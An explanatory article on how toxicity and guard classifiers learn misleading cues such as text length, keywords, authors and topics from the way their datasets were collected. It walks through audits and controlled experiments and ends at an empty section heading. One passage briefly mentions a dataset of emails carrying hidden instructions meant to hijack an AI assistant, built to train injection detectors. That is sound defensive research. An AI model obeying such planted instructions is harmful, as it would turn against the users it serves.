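# Data-collection artefacts in toxicity classifiers: text length, formatting and other misleading features

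## How a toxicity classifier can learn how its data were collected

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores text by how likely readers are to judge it rude, abusive or hateful. Platforms and publishers use the scores to sort, hold back or remove comments. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. Jigsaw offers it for giving feedback to commenters, helping moderators review comments and letting readers filter out abuse, according to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 29 that used it to filter language models' training text and 61 that used it to evaluate such models. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement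 and Transition Period*.

Jigsaw built Perspective in the usual way, by training it on examples. When Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) reviewed 63 abuse datasets in *Directions in abusive language training data*, nearly all systems for detecting online abuse learned from a training dataset. An abuse dataset is a collection of texts that people have labelled for toxicity, abuse, offensive language or hate speech. A program trained on one can learn any regularity in it, including those that come from how the texts were collected and have nothing to do with abuse. Length is the standard example. Dixon, Li and colleagues reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that toxic comments tended to be shorter than harmless ones in the Wikipedia data used for several early classifiers.

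### Where the labels come from

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked crowd-workers whether comments from Wikipedia discussion pages contained a personal attack. Workers first had to pass a ten-question test, and at least ten of them judged each comment. Their answers can be turned into a label by majority vote or by taking the share of workers who voted "attack". If seven out of ten did, the first method gives the label "attack" and the second gives 0.7. Agreement between workers was moderate at best, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

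A label depends on who answered and what they were asked. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey in which participants who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment toxic, other things being equal. When Perspective rated content as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed that it was. The wording of the question matters too. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that either condition was enough under the labelling scheme.

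The choice of comments matters at least as much. Wulczyn and colleagues first labelled 37,611 randomly chosen comments and found attacks in only 0.9% of them, too few to train on comfortably. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. The base rate, or share of texts labelled toxic, was 16.9% in that sample and 11.7% in the merged collection, which doesn't match the rate in any actual stream of Wikipedia comments.

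### What training rewards

Training adjusts the numbers inside a classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible on average. The procedure looks for the function f that gives the lowest value of

average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n is the number of texts, xᵢ is a text, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ (the loss) is a penalty that grows as the score departs from the label. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation. Wulczyn and colleagues used cross-entropy as the penalty: for a plain yes-or-no label, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer.

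A feature is useful in training if it lowers the classifier's average error on the training data, whether or not it has anything to do with rudeness. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) regard this as the central weakness of the training method. The usual example, repeated in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), is a network that learns to tell cows from camels by whether the landscape is green or beige.

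An invented dataset shows the size of the temptation. It has 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic.

| | Toxic | Harmless | All | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short comments | 700 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 17.5% |
| Long comments | 300 | 5,700 | 6,000 | 5% |
| All comments | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10% |

Before we know anything about a comment, the odds that it is toxic are 1,000 to 9,000, or 0.111. Short comments make up 70% of the toxic comments and 36.7% (3,300 out of 9,000) of the harmless ones. Learning that a comment is short therefore multiplies the odds of toxicity by 0.70 divided by 0.367, or about 1.9, which gives 0.212, the 700 to 3,300 in the top row. Learning that it is long multiplies the original odds by about 0.47.

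Length alone does not change a classifier's decisions. Toxic comments are a minority even among short comments, so a classifier given only length would be most accurate (90%) if it labelled every comment harmless. But training minimises the loss, and length can lower that. A model that gives every comment a 10% chance of being toxic has an average cross-entropy of 0.325, in natural logarithms. A model that gives short comments 17.5% and long ones 5% has a cross-entropy of 0.305, about 6% lower, without using any of the words.

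Length improves accuracy when a model combines it with other evidence. Suppose that some comments, judged by their wording alone, are equally likely to be toxic or harmless, as might happen with sarcasm, and that length is related to toxicity among them as it is in the whole dataset. A model that ignores length can only guess, and gets half of them right. One that labels the short comments toxic and the long ones harmless is right about 70% of the toxic comments and 63.3% of the harmless ones, or 67% overall.

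Real collections contain ratios of about this size. In the Wikipedia data, about 97.5% of the attacks came from the blocked-user sample, compared with 63.5% of the comments without an attack, as calculated from the counts. Any feature that distinguishes the two samples, perhaps a topic or phrase common in the quarrels that precede a block, could therefore multiply the odds of an attack by up to about 1.5 without being abusive itself.

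A model trained on such data doesn't have to rely on length, because it can also learn from the words. One reason it may rely on length anyway, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), is that training tends to favour whichever pattern is easier to learn or less noisy in the data. Very large models can also use length for most comments and memorise the exceptions, such as the 300 long toxic comments in the invented dataset, instead of learning what makes those comments toxic.

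### Artefacts, spurious correlations and shortcuts

An artefact is a pattern in a dataset that comes from how people collected, labelled or processed the texts, rather than from the concept they meant to label. A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that appears in the training data but may not hold where the classifier is used. A shortcut is an artefact that a trained classifier relies on.

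*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes spurious correlations that arise in the world from those that arise in sampling. Water birds appear in front of water more often than land birds do, so a photograph's background predicts the bird even in a perfect sample. If only the photographs of water birds carried a photographer's signature, that correlation would come from how the photographs were collected. A correlation between text length and toxicity could have either origin. People may well write insults more briefly than arguments, or a collector may have taken the insults from a chat channel and the harmless texts from an encyclopaedia. In the first case, it is disputed whether a classifier may legitimately use length.

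Three claims about text length are often confused, though each needs its own evidence: that length is correlated with toxicity in the dataset, that the classifier uses length in its predictions, and that the classifier performs worse on texts of some lengths.

Counting can show that a feature is associated with a label in the dataset, but not that a classifier uses the feature. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give a counterexample from another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. A pattern that paired words such as "always" in one sentence with "never" in the other had an odds ratio of 10 with one of the labels, meaning that the odds of that label were ten times as high with the pattern as without it. (The odds ratio for short against long comments in the invented dataset is 4.) They had a language model rewrite the texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning,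 then checked whether the classifiers' predictions changed. Neither of the two classifiers they tested, BERT and RoBERTa, depended on the pattern.

A classifier can perform worse on some lengths without using length to make its decisions. A program that labels every comment harmless ignores length, but in the invented dataset it is 95% accurate on long comments and 82.5% accurate on short ones because a larger share of the short comments are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult after that point could not affect the score. This limit can cause errors on long texts even if the classifier has not learned to use length as a shortcut.

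Conversely, a model can rely heavily on length and be more accurate at every length, as long as the relationship between length and toxicity in the data stays the same. Among the even-odds comments above, the model that uses length correctly classifies about 66% of the short ones and 68% of the long ones, compared with 50% of each by guessing.

### Why a random test split hides the problem

Developers test a classifier on texts that they kept out of training, and they often report its recall, false positive rate and AUC. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. In the invented dataset, a rule that flags every short comment has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 36.7%. AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on a threshold for flagging. It is the probability that a random toxic text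 scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ordering. The rule's AUC is 0.67, well above chance, although it uses only the length of a comment.

Test texts usually come from the same dataset as the training texts. Wulczyn and colleagues divided their comments at random in the ratio 3:1:1, with the largest part for training and the others for tuning and testing. If the invented dataset is split the same way, the test part will hold about 800 short comments, 140 of them toxic, and 1,200 long ones, 60 of them toxic. Knowing that a comment is short still multiplies the odds that it is toxic by 1.9, so whatever the model learned from length in training also raises its test score. For this reason, spurious correlations often don't reduce measured accuracy, as *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) notes,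 with toxicity among its examples.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the point with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network could sort them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position, and all three rules score well on test pictures with the same layout. Their network had learned position, which they discovered only when they moved the shapes and its performance fell to chance.

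Moving the shapes is an out-of-distribution test, meaning a test on data gathered or arranged differently from the training data. A second source of comments might have the opposite length pattern, with 70% of toxic comments long and 63.3% of harmless ones short. The model that relies on length would then be right on only a third of the even-odds comments from this source, which is worse than guessing. Real classifiers can do even worse. In *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) trained RoBERTa on texts whose classes did not overlap in length. It scored 100% on tests with the same length pattern and, on three of four datasets, 0% on tests with the pattern reversed.

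A test on data from the same source as the training data can favour the worse model. Grunenwald and colleagues added misleading features to collections of book reviews, news articles and film plots, then compared ordinary training with a method that penalises features whose link to the label varies between sources. On held-out data where the added features kept their original link to the label, ordinary training scored higher in all nine comparisons, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When that link was reversed, it scored lower in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A complete reversal is more extreme than most changes a classifier encounters in use, so these figures should not be used to estimate losses for toxicity classifiers. The change in ranking is still worrying, because anyone who chose by the usual test score would have chosen the model that depended more on the misleading features.

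Held-out data from the same source are still useful, but a single overall accuracy figure hides the problem. Ravuru and Srivastava trained a BERT classifier on CivilComments, a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity and for the identities they mention. Its overall accuracy was 92.6%. They then split the test comments into sixteen groups by label and by which of eight identities a comment mentioned. The classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst, known as worst-group accuracy, was 59.0%.

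### What the errors cost

A length shortcut causes errors on bias-conflicting examples, where the artefact points to the wrong label. In the invented dataset, these are the 3,300 short harmless comments and the 300 long toxic ones. A platform using such a classifier may remove a curt but innocent reply and leave up a page of carefully written abuse.

False alarms matter more in practice than in a typical test, because real abuse is rare. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or 290 in every 100,000, based on 540,000 tweets that were representative of one day on Twitter and labelled by trained native speakers. A classifier that caught all 290 but had a false positive rate of just 1% would also flag almost 1,000 harmless tweets.

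No classifier in the study came close to that. Whatever threshold the team chose, the classifiers either flagged large amounts of harmless text or missed much of the hate, as did GPT-5.1, a general language model the team used without training it on labelled examples. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier study of a representative day on Twitter, also found that academic test sets largely overestimate performance on randomly drawn posts. Tonneau and colleagues trace the false alarms mainly to profane or aggressive tweets that attack no protected group, and do not attribute the errors to length. A length shortcut, where a classifier has one, would therefore add to a problem that is already serious.

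The same classifiers were much better at ranking, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. The team therefore recommends using software to rank posts and leaving the decisions to human moderators. This protects the writer of a curt but harmless reply, since a moderator can see that it is harmless. It does less for the target of a long abusive message, because moderators may never reach the message if its length has lowered its score.

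## What audits of abuse datasets find

An audit of an abuse dataset counts how often some feature, such as a word, an author or a range of lengths, occurs under each label. It needs the texts and their labels but no trained classifier. Much of what auditors have found stems from the rarity of abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain 10 to 300 abusive tweets. Vidgen and Derczynski put the rate on real platforms at probably under 1%, yet abusive texts made up 36.7% of the average dataset in their review.

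Researchers collect abusive text by looking where they expect to find it. They search for slurs or hashtags, follow particular users or communities, or collect during a heated event. Some start with a random sample and add likely abuse to it, as Wulczyn and colleagues did with comments by blocked Wikipedia users. Others start with a targeted search, so their choices largely determine what the texts are about. Wiegand and colleagues call the first method boosted random sampling and the second biased sampling. Of the six datasets they examined, three used each method.

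### Searching by keyword

In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) compared three tweet datasets, AbuseEval, Davidson and Founta. They grouped the labels into abuse (including hate speech), offensive language without abusive intent, and normal speech. They then searched each tweet for 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words from two public lists. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

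| Dataset | Tweets | All tweets with a keyword | Abuse | Offensive | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 14,100 | 14.6% | 26.1% | 41.3% | 6.2% |
| Davidson | 24,783 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 95.9% |
| Founta | 99,996 | 31.9% | 53.8% | 87.5% | 8.1% |

The Davidson team searched Twitter for slurs and added the timelines of the users it found. Nearly every tweet in the dataset, harmless or not, therefore contains a keyword, so the presence of one barely helps predict the label. The Founta team drew a random sample, then used word lists and negative sentiment to raise the share of abuse. In that dataset, 83% of the tweets with a keyword are offensive or abusive, compared with 8% of those without. The AbuseEval tweets came from searches for milder phrases, such as "you are" and "gun control".

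The dataset that relied most on keyword search did not have the strongest link between keywords and labels. Yin and Zubiaga measured the link with a chi-squared statistic, which increases as the counts move further from those expected if keywords and labels were independent. It is about 57,300 for Founta, 1,800 for AbuseEval and 600 for Davidson. Chi-squared also increases with the number of texts, but the order is the same for Cramér's V, which corrects for size and runs from 0 (no association) to 1, with values of 0.76, 0.36 and 0.16.

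Yin and Zubiaga attribute the difference partly to labelling. The Founta crowd-workers began with very brief definitions, and the team settled the final labels only after a first round. The Davidson team gave its workers a paragraph on each label and told them not to judge tweets by isolated words. Founta's mixture of ordinary tweets and tweets chosen for their wording may also have strengthened the link, though the counts are not enough to separate the two causes.

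Keyword search also changes which abuse gets into the data. In all three datasets, abuse contains keywords less often than merely offensive language does, so a search for slurs brings in proportionally more swearing. Abuse makes up 7% of the offensive and abusive tweets in Davidson, 15% in Founta and 63% in AbuseEval. These shares differ partly because the abuse label in Davidson and Founta covers only hate speech.

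### A few authors and a single topic

Wiegand and colleagues examined the Waseem dataset, 16,165 tweets labelled for racism and sexism, because a classifier's score on it looked suspiciously high. They had trained the same simple classifier, FastText, on six datasets and measured its F1, averaged over the abusive and harmless labels. For one label, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P (precision) is the share of texts given the label that deserve it and R is recall. Other datasets whose abuse contained few openly abusive words gave low scores, as expected, because sarcasm and stereotypes are harder to recognise than insults. Only 44% of Waseem's abusive tweets contained a word from their abuse lexicon, but the classifier scored 80.5, against 71.8 on the Warner dataset, where the proportion was 51%.

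One explanation is that a single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. If a random split puts tweets by the same account in both the training and test sets, a classifier can score well by recognising that account's style and favourite subjects. Two other research groups had proposed giving classifiers information about authors and tested the idea only on this dataset, where it worked well.

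The tweets also have a narrow subject. Many of the sexist ones concern women as football commentators, and the collectors added no ordinary tweets about sport to balance them. Wiegand and colleagues exposed this with a standard audit tool, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word t and a label c occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(t, c) = log [ p(t, c) / (p(t) × p(c)) ]

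A PMI of zero means no association. The formula works for any feature, including length. In the invented dataset of 10,000 comments, 7% are both short and toxic, 40% are short and 10% are toxic, so the ratio is 0.07/(0.4 × 0.1) = 1.75 and the PMI, its natural logarithm, is 0.56. PMI is known to be unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs only once, in a toxic comment, has a ratio of 10, the highest possible in that dataset.

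The ten words with the highest PMI for abuse in the Founta tweets were all profanities, slurs or insults, but the top four in the Waseem tweets were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Wiegand and colleagues used a classifier trained on the Waseem tweets to label 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive. The team checked the tweets by hand and judged at most 5% to be abusive, which implies a false positive rate of at least 68%.

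They also deleted words and retrained the classifier. Removing 25 topic words with no evident connection to abuse lowered F1 within the dataset from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 terms that the collectors had used as search queries lowered it from 80.5 to 76.3. The search terms helped predict the label because some were associated with one class. For example, "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones.

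Other datasets had their own accidental cues. "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the best predictors of abuse in the Warner dataset, because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In the Kumar dataset of Facebook posts, common Arabic personal names predicted abuse. *Features or Spurious Artifacts?* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2022) ranks "Trump" seventh among the words and word fragments tied to hate in the Founta tweets, and gives the period of collection as one possible source of such associations. Vidgen and Derczynski warn about collecting data from a period chosen around one event. They add that researchers have sampled far-right communities more than far-left ones, so classifiers may learn a political style along with the hatred.

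If the cues are specific to one dataset, they should not help a classifier on another. Wiegand and colleagues therefore tested each of their six classifiers on the five datasets it was not trained on. The last column shows averages calculated from their scores.

| Training data | Sampling | F1 on its own data | Best F1 elsewhere | Worst F1 elsewhere | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
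| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | boosted random | 88.2 | 85.8 | 60.3 | 69.7 |
| Founta | boosted random | 87.3 | 84.7 | 61.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi | boosted random | 83.3 | 73.3 | 60.2 | 65.6 |
| Warner | biased | 71.8 | 61.8 | 49.3 | 54.9 |
| Waseem | biased | 80.5 | 61.7 | 53.0 | 58.4 |
| Kumar | biased | 70.4 | 69.3 | 55.7 | 62.6 |

The Kaggle and Founta classifiers transferred well to each other, and Wiegand and colleagues take the poor transfer of the other group as a sign of sampling bias. The case is strong for Waseem, which lost an average of 22 points, the most of the six. It is weaker for Warner, which lost 17 points, about as much as the three boosted random samples, and for Kumar, which lost the least, at 8 points. Warner and Kumar also scored low on their own datasets, so their poor results elsewhere may reflect harder material or different definitions of abuse as much as misleading cues.

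### Taking the harmless texts from somewhere else

Vidgen and Derczynski found four datasets that contain only abuse. For three of them, people who work against hate speech wrote the texts for research. Anyone who trains a classifier on such a dataset has to find harmless texts elsewhere, and every difference between the two sources then predicts the label.

Guard models, classifiers that screen requests to a language model or its answers for harmful content, are commonly trained on harmful and harmless examples from different sources. Their task differs from judging rudeness, but the data problem is the same. The training set in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) combines 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to provoke bad answers, with 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. The main test set uses harmful prompts from three other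 collections but again takes its harmless ones from AlpacaEval, so a classifier that had only learned to recognise AlpacaEval would score very well on the harmless half.

*SafeThinker* (2026) describes a classifier trained on harmless texts from two sources, Dolly and OpenAssistant, and harmful texts from a third. With two harmless sources, the style of one doesn't identify all the harmless texts, but each source still has only one label. *MoJE* (2024) also took harmless and harmful texts from separate sources, and 11 of the 17 datasets in the benchmark of *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) have a single label. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that in many datasets of attacks on language models, the attacks come late in the prompt, contain particular strings or cover few topics.

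Pooling data from several sources can link length to the label even when each source contains both labels. In *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech* (2019), Reddit comments average 58.0 tokens (words or pieces of words) and Gab posts average 35.6. About 24% of the Reddit comments are hateful, against 43% of the Gab posts. If length were unrelated to hate on either platform, hateful texts in the pooled data would still average 41.5 tokens and harmless ones 46.2, because Gab supplies a larger share of the hateful texts than of the harmless ones. Other pairs of platforms have a larger ratio between average lengths, such as Wikipedia comments (25 tokens) and tweets (8) in *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018).

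### Machine-written texts

A language model can supply the missing harmless texts. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) started with 272 emails containing hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI assistant, but no harmless emails, so it used a language model to rewrite each email without the attack. This keeps the subject matter the same under both labels, which texts borrowed from elsewhere would not. But every harmless email has been rewritten by a language model, and is probably shorter because the attack was removed.

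*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) checks for such artefacts in pairs of answers used to train reward models, which learn to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. In the two sets meant to teach a preference for harmful advice, length was nearly balanced, with preferred answers 6% and 9% shorter. In the control set, meant to teach only politeness, preferred answers were 29% longer and had 37% more hedging words. The preferred answer had an exclamation mark in 41% of the control pairs, and the rejected answer never did. A rule that picks the answer with the exclamation mark, and guesses when there is none, would be right on 70.5% of the control pairs.

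### What preprocessing adds and hides

Most classifiers process only the beginning of a long text. Yin and Zubiaga's models process up to 70 tokens, and Baillargeon and Lamontagne's up to 512. In the Yelp reviews that Baillargeon and Lamontagne used, the truncated texts form a spike at the upper end of the length distribution. After truncation, texts of 600 and 6,000 tokens have the same length, and if long texts are more common under one label, a full window becomes a cue for that label. Auditors therefore need to measure length both before and after truncation.

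Data cleaning can also introduce misleading features. Ramponi and Tonelli replaced user names, links and email addresses with standard placeholders before ranking tokens by their association with hate. In the Founta tweets, "rt", which marks a retweet, ranked third and the placeholder for a user name ranked fifth, though neither is hateful.

They also removed 10,911 duplicates from Founta, including tweets with more than 100 copies. Some copies differed only in their links, so they became identical once placeholders replaced the links. Duplicates inflate the association scores of the words they contain, and a random split can put the same tweet in both the training and test data.

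### A catalogue of misleading words

Earlier studies of bias in hate speech classifiers mostly looked at words for social groups, such as "gay" or "muslim". Ramponi and Tonelli wanted to remove misleading words from training data, so they first made a broader catalogue. They separated words that can reasonably indicate hate from those that should not, then divided each group by whether the words relate to identity. "Idiots", for example, is a reasonable sign of hate that is unrelated to identity. "Women" is a misleading sign related to identity, and "people", "streets" and "yeah" are misleading signs unrelated to it.

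One audit used data from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, choosing datasets whose creators had not searched by keyword or user. It computed a weighted form of pointwise mutual information (PMI) for every token on each platform, then rescaled the scores and averaged them across the four. Two annotators classified the top 200 tokens. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after discussion. The published list of tokens that both considered misleading has 40 related to identity and 82 unrelated to it, so an audit limited to identity words would have missed two thirds of the list.

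Many of the 82 are word endings, and some entries, such as "genocide" and "murdered", could be disputed. The averaging also makes collection artefacts harder to find, because it lowers the rank of tokens that predict hate on only one platform. For example, "rt" and "trump" are both near the top for Twitter but missing from the final list. The separate rankings are more useful for finding traces of how one dataset was gathered. Ramponi and Tonelli propose that every new dataset come with such a ranking, listing at least the top ten tokens for each label of interest, along with the label's definition and the method used.

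### Is toxic text shorter?

The relationship between length and abuse varies across datasets. Toxic comments tended to be shorter in the Wikipedia data of Dixon and colleagues. In *SWSR* (2021), a corpus of 8,969 comments from the Chinese platform Weibo, the average sexist comment was 50% longer, in characters, than the average non-sexist one. A classifier that had learned from the Wikipedia data to associate short comments with toxicity would be wrong about the Weibo comments. The two corpora differ in language, platform and type of abuse, so the comparison does not show what causes the difference. A few very long comments can also raise an average considerably.

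Few published studies report text length by label. In *Toxic Comments Hunter*, Wang and Zhu (2022) expected toxic comments to be short because people write them to vent. They plotted lengths by label for Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments but gave no figures that would show whether the toxic ones were shorter.

For guard models, the available figures mostly compare prompt lengths between whole datasets, not between harmful and harmless prompts. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) reports median prompt lengths of 55 to 136 characters in Aegis, BeaverTails and AILuminate, and over 700 in GretelAI and WildGuardMix. The paper attributes this difference partly to how the teams collected their prompts. If a developer took harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless ones from WildGuardMix, a model trained on them could learn to associate short prompts with harm. Swapping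 the sources could reverse the association.

Length can also indicate the type of harm. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) pooled prompts for image generators and found that their lengths peaked at about 12 and 45 words, with each category of harm clustered near one of the peaks. In the machine-generated safety data of *ThinkSafe* (2026), answers to harmful prompts were consistently shorter than answers to harmless ones. Those data are used to train language models to answer safely, but a classifier trained on the same answers to recognise harmful requests could learn to rely on length.

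### A classifier that sees only length

Average lengths are a poor guide to how well length predicts the label. A more direct audit is to train a classifier on length alone and test it on held-out texts. Baillargeon and Lamontagne used such a classifier for another purpose, to find the length cut-off that best separated positive from negative reviews, which was 92 tokens for Amazon and 127 for Yelp. The same method works for format, with inputs such as the number of exclamation marks, the share of capital letters or the presence of a link.

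AUC is a better score for this audit than accuracy. In the invented dataset, using length would not improve accuracy, but it gives an AUC of 0.67, above the 0.5 expected by chance. The classifier should also be able to give short and long texts the same label and medium-length texts the other. If half of the toxic comments were shorter than every harmless one and the other half were longer, ranking by length would give an AUC of 0.5, even though length would separate the labels perfectly.

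Baillargeon and Lamontagne remark that text length affects few public datasets, and that they encountered the problem in private insurance files. Their own tests are consistent with this. The lengths of positive and negative reviews overlapped by about 92% on Amazon and 88% on Yelp. On those two datasets and two sentence-pair datasets, the results of RoBERTa trained on the unaltered texts differed by at most 1.2 percentage points between test sets with opposite length patterns. But none of the four is an abuse dataset, and Baillargeon and Lamontagne don't report how many public datasets are affected.

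Length differs by label in both the Wikipedia and Weibo corpora, which are public. Neither comparison includes the overlap between the length distributions or a length-only AUC, so it is unclear how much a classifier could gain from length. Even if the remark held for each public dataset on its own, developers who pool datasets would still be at risk, as the Reddit and Gab figures show.

### From counts to classifiers

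Counts alone cannot show whether a classifier uses a cue, so Yin and Zubiaga compared their counts with the behaviour of BERT models trained on the three datasets, with mixed results. The models wrongly flagged harmless tweets containing keywords most often on Founta, less often on AbuseEval and least often on Davidson. The datasets rank in the same order by how strongly keywords are associated with abuse.

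Models trained on each of the three datasets tended strongly to classify tweets without keywords as harmless, even on Davidson, where keywords and labels were only weakly related. Yin and Zubiaga suggest that the Davidson model had too few such tweets to learn from. Only 220 of the dataset's 24,783 tweets lack a keyword, and 49 of those are offensive or abusive.

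## Experiments that add a misleading feature to the training data

A natural dataset contains many cues, so it is hard to tell which of them a classifier uses. To test a particular cue, experimenters can discard texts from an ordinary dataset until an irrelevant feature predicts the label. They train a classifier on the remaining texts, then test it on texts where the feature predicts the same label as in training and on texts where it predicts the opposite label. If accuracy is much lower on the second set, the classifier was relying on the feature or on something correlated with it.

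### Reviews sorted by length

Baillargeon and Lamontagne made text length a misleading feature in the Amazon and Yelp reviews and in two sets of sentence pairs, MNLI and QNLI. In the Amazon training data, they kept only negative reviews above the 92-token cut-off and only positive reviews below it. They split the test reviews into those that fitted this rule and those that broke it. They treated the other datasets similarly, then fine-tuned RoBERTa, an existing language model, on the labelled texts.

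These models scored 100% on texts that fitted the rule. On texts that broke it, they scored 0% on three of the datasets and 13.3% on MNLI, where guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. Accuracy on the whole Amazon test set was 53.4%, compared with 94.7% for the same model trained on unaltered reviews.

The model did exactly what a length rule would do, so the rule's accuracy on ordinary Amazon reviews is also 53.4%. On Yelp reviews it is 56.0%. Length therefore predicts the sentiment of natural reviews very weakly. The words predict it well, and they were still in the altered training data, but length predicted the labels there perfectly, so the model could fit the data using length alone.

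Changing the model did not change the result on Yelp. A larger version of RoBERTa and two other models, Electra and BigBird, also scored 100% on reviews that fitted the rule and less than 0.03% on reviews that broke it.

### Partly overlapping lengths

Length rarely separates labels so cleanly in real data, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne also built training sets in which the length ranges of the two labels partly overlapped. For 50% overlap on Yelp, they kept positive reviews of up to 230 tokens and negative reviews of at least 90, so a review of 90 to 230 tokens could have either label.

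| Training data | Overlap | All test reviews | Same length pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92% (unaltered) | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Amazon | 80% | 88% | 97% | 77% |
| Amazon | 50% | 70% | 98% | 38% |
| Amazon | 25% | 60% | 99% | 15% |
| Yelp | 88% (unaltered) | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Yelp | 80% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| Yelp | 50% | 75% | 99% | 43% |
| Yelp | 25% | 64% | 100% | 19% |

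As the overlap shrinks, accuracy rises on reviews with the same length pattern as the training data and falls on the others. A developer who tested only on reviews with the same pattern would think the Amazon model trained at 50% overlap was better than the original, because its accuracy is 98% and the original's is 95%.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne propose the overlap ratio as a simple estimate of how serious the problem is in a dataset, but it may not apply to unfiltered data. Their method cuts off the ends of the length distributions, so at 50% overlap every Yelp review below 90 or above 230 tokens still has a fixed label. In the invented dataset of 10,000 comments, the length distributions of toxic and harmless comments overlap by about 67%, which would put it between the 80% and 50% rows. But short and long comments there can both have either label, so length alone never determines the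 label and the words always help to predict it. Two datasets with the same overlap could therefore produce shortcuts of quite different strength.

### Where the shortcut forms

Baillargeon and Lamontagne also trained each of RoBERTa's three main parts separately on data with no overlap. The embedding layer turns tokens and their positions into numbers, the encoder combines information from across the text, and the classification head turns the encoder's output into a label. Training only the encoder reproduced the full shortcut, with 100% accuracy on the same pattern and 0% on the reversed one. Training only the head gave 98% and 51%, so the existing encoder's output must already have contained information the head could use to tell long texts from short ones.

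Training only the embedding layer gave 54% and 55% on the two tests. Baillargeon and Lamontagne find it surprising that this layer learned nothing, since it records token positions. But a model close to chance on both tests has learned neither sentiment nor length, so the result is little evidence of whether position information contributes to the shortcut when the whole model is trained.

### Discarding texts and rewriting them

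Baillargeon and Lamontagne greatly improved accuracy by discarding every training review whose length fell outside the range that the two labels shared, then training a new model. For Amazon, accuracy on the ordinary test set rose from 70.3% to 95.2% at 50% overlap, and from 60.0% to 94.7% at 25% overlap, where the shared range ran only from 70 to 85 tokens. For Yelp, it rose from 74.6% to 97.8% at 50% overlap and from 64.5% to 97.5% at 25%.

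These gains depended on having plenty of data (Amazon's original training set had 3.6 million reviews). They also depended on the bias having been created by cutting off the ends of the distributions, which meant that discarding the ends could remove it. In the invented dataset both labels occur at every length, so this repair would discard nothing. A developer could instead give short and long comments the same base rate by discarding 4,286 of the 5,700 long harmless comments, or 43% of the whole dataset. If the two labels had no lengths in common, neither approach would be possible.

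The other repair rewrote the training texts to bring their lengths closer together. RoBERTa inserted words into reviews from the short class and replaced pairs of words with single words in reviews from the long class. Accuracy rose in six of eight comparisons, for instance from 70.3% to 77.2% for Amazon at 50% overlap. On Yelp, it fell from 74.6% to 73.9% at 50% overlap and from 94.4% to 86.6% at 80%, although the rewriting had increased the overlap in both cases. One possible reason is that editing the two classes differently gave the model a new cue in place of length.

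These figures all come from single training runs, so differences of a point or so mean little. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger effects, given their size and regularity. A more important limit is that none of the datasets concerned abuse, and the shortcut barely showed on the unaltered data.

### Identity mentions and invariant risk minimisation

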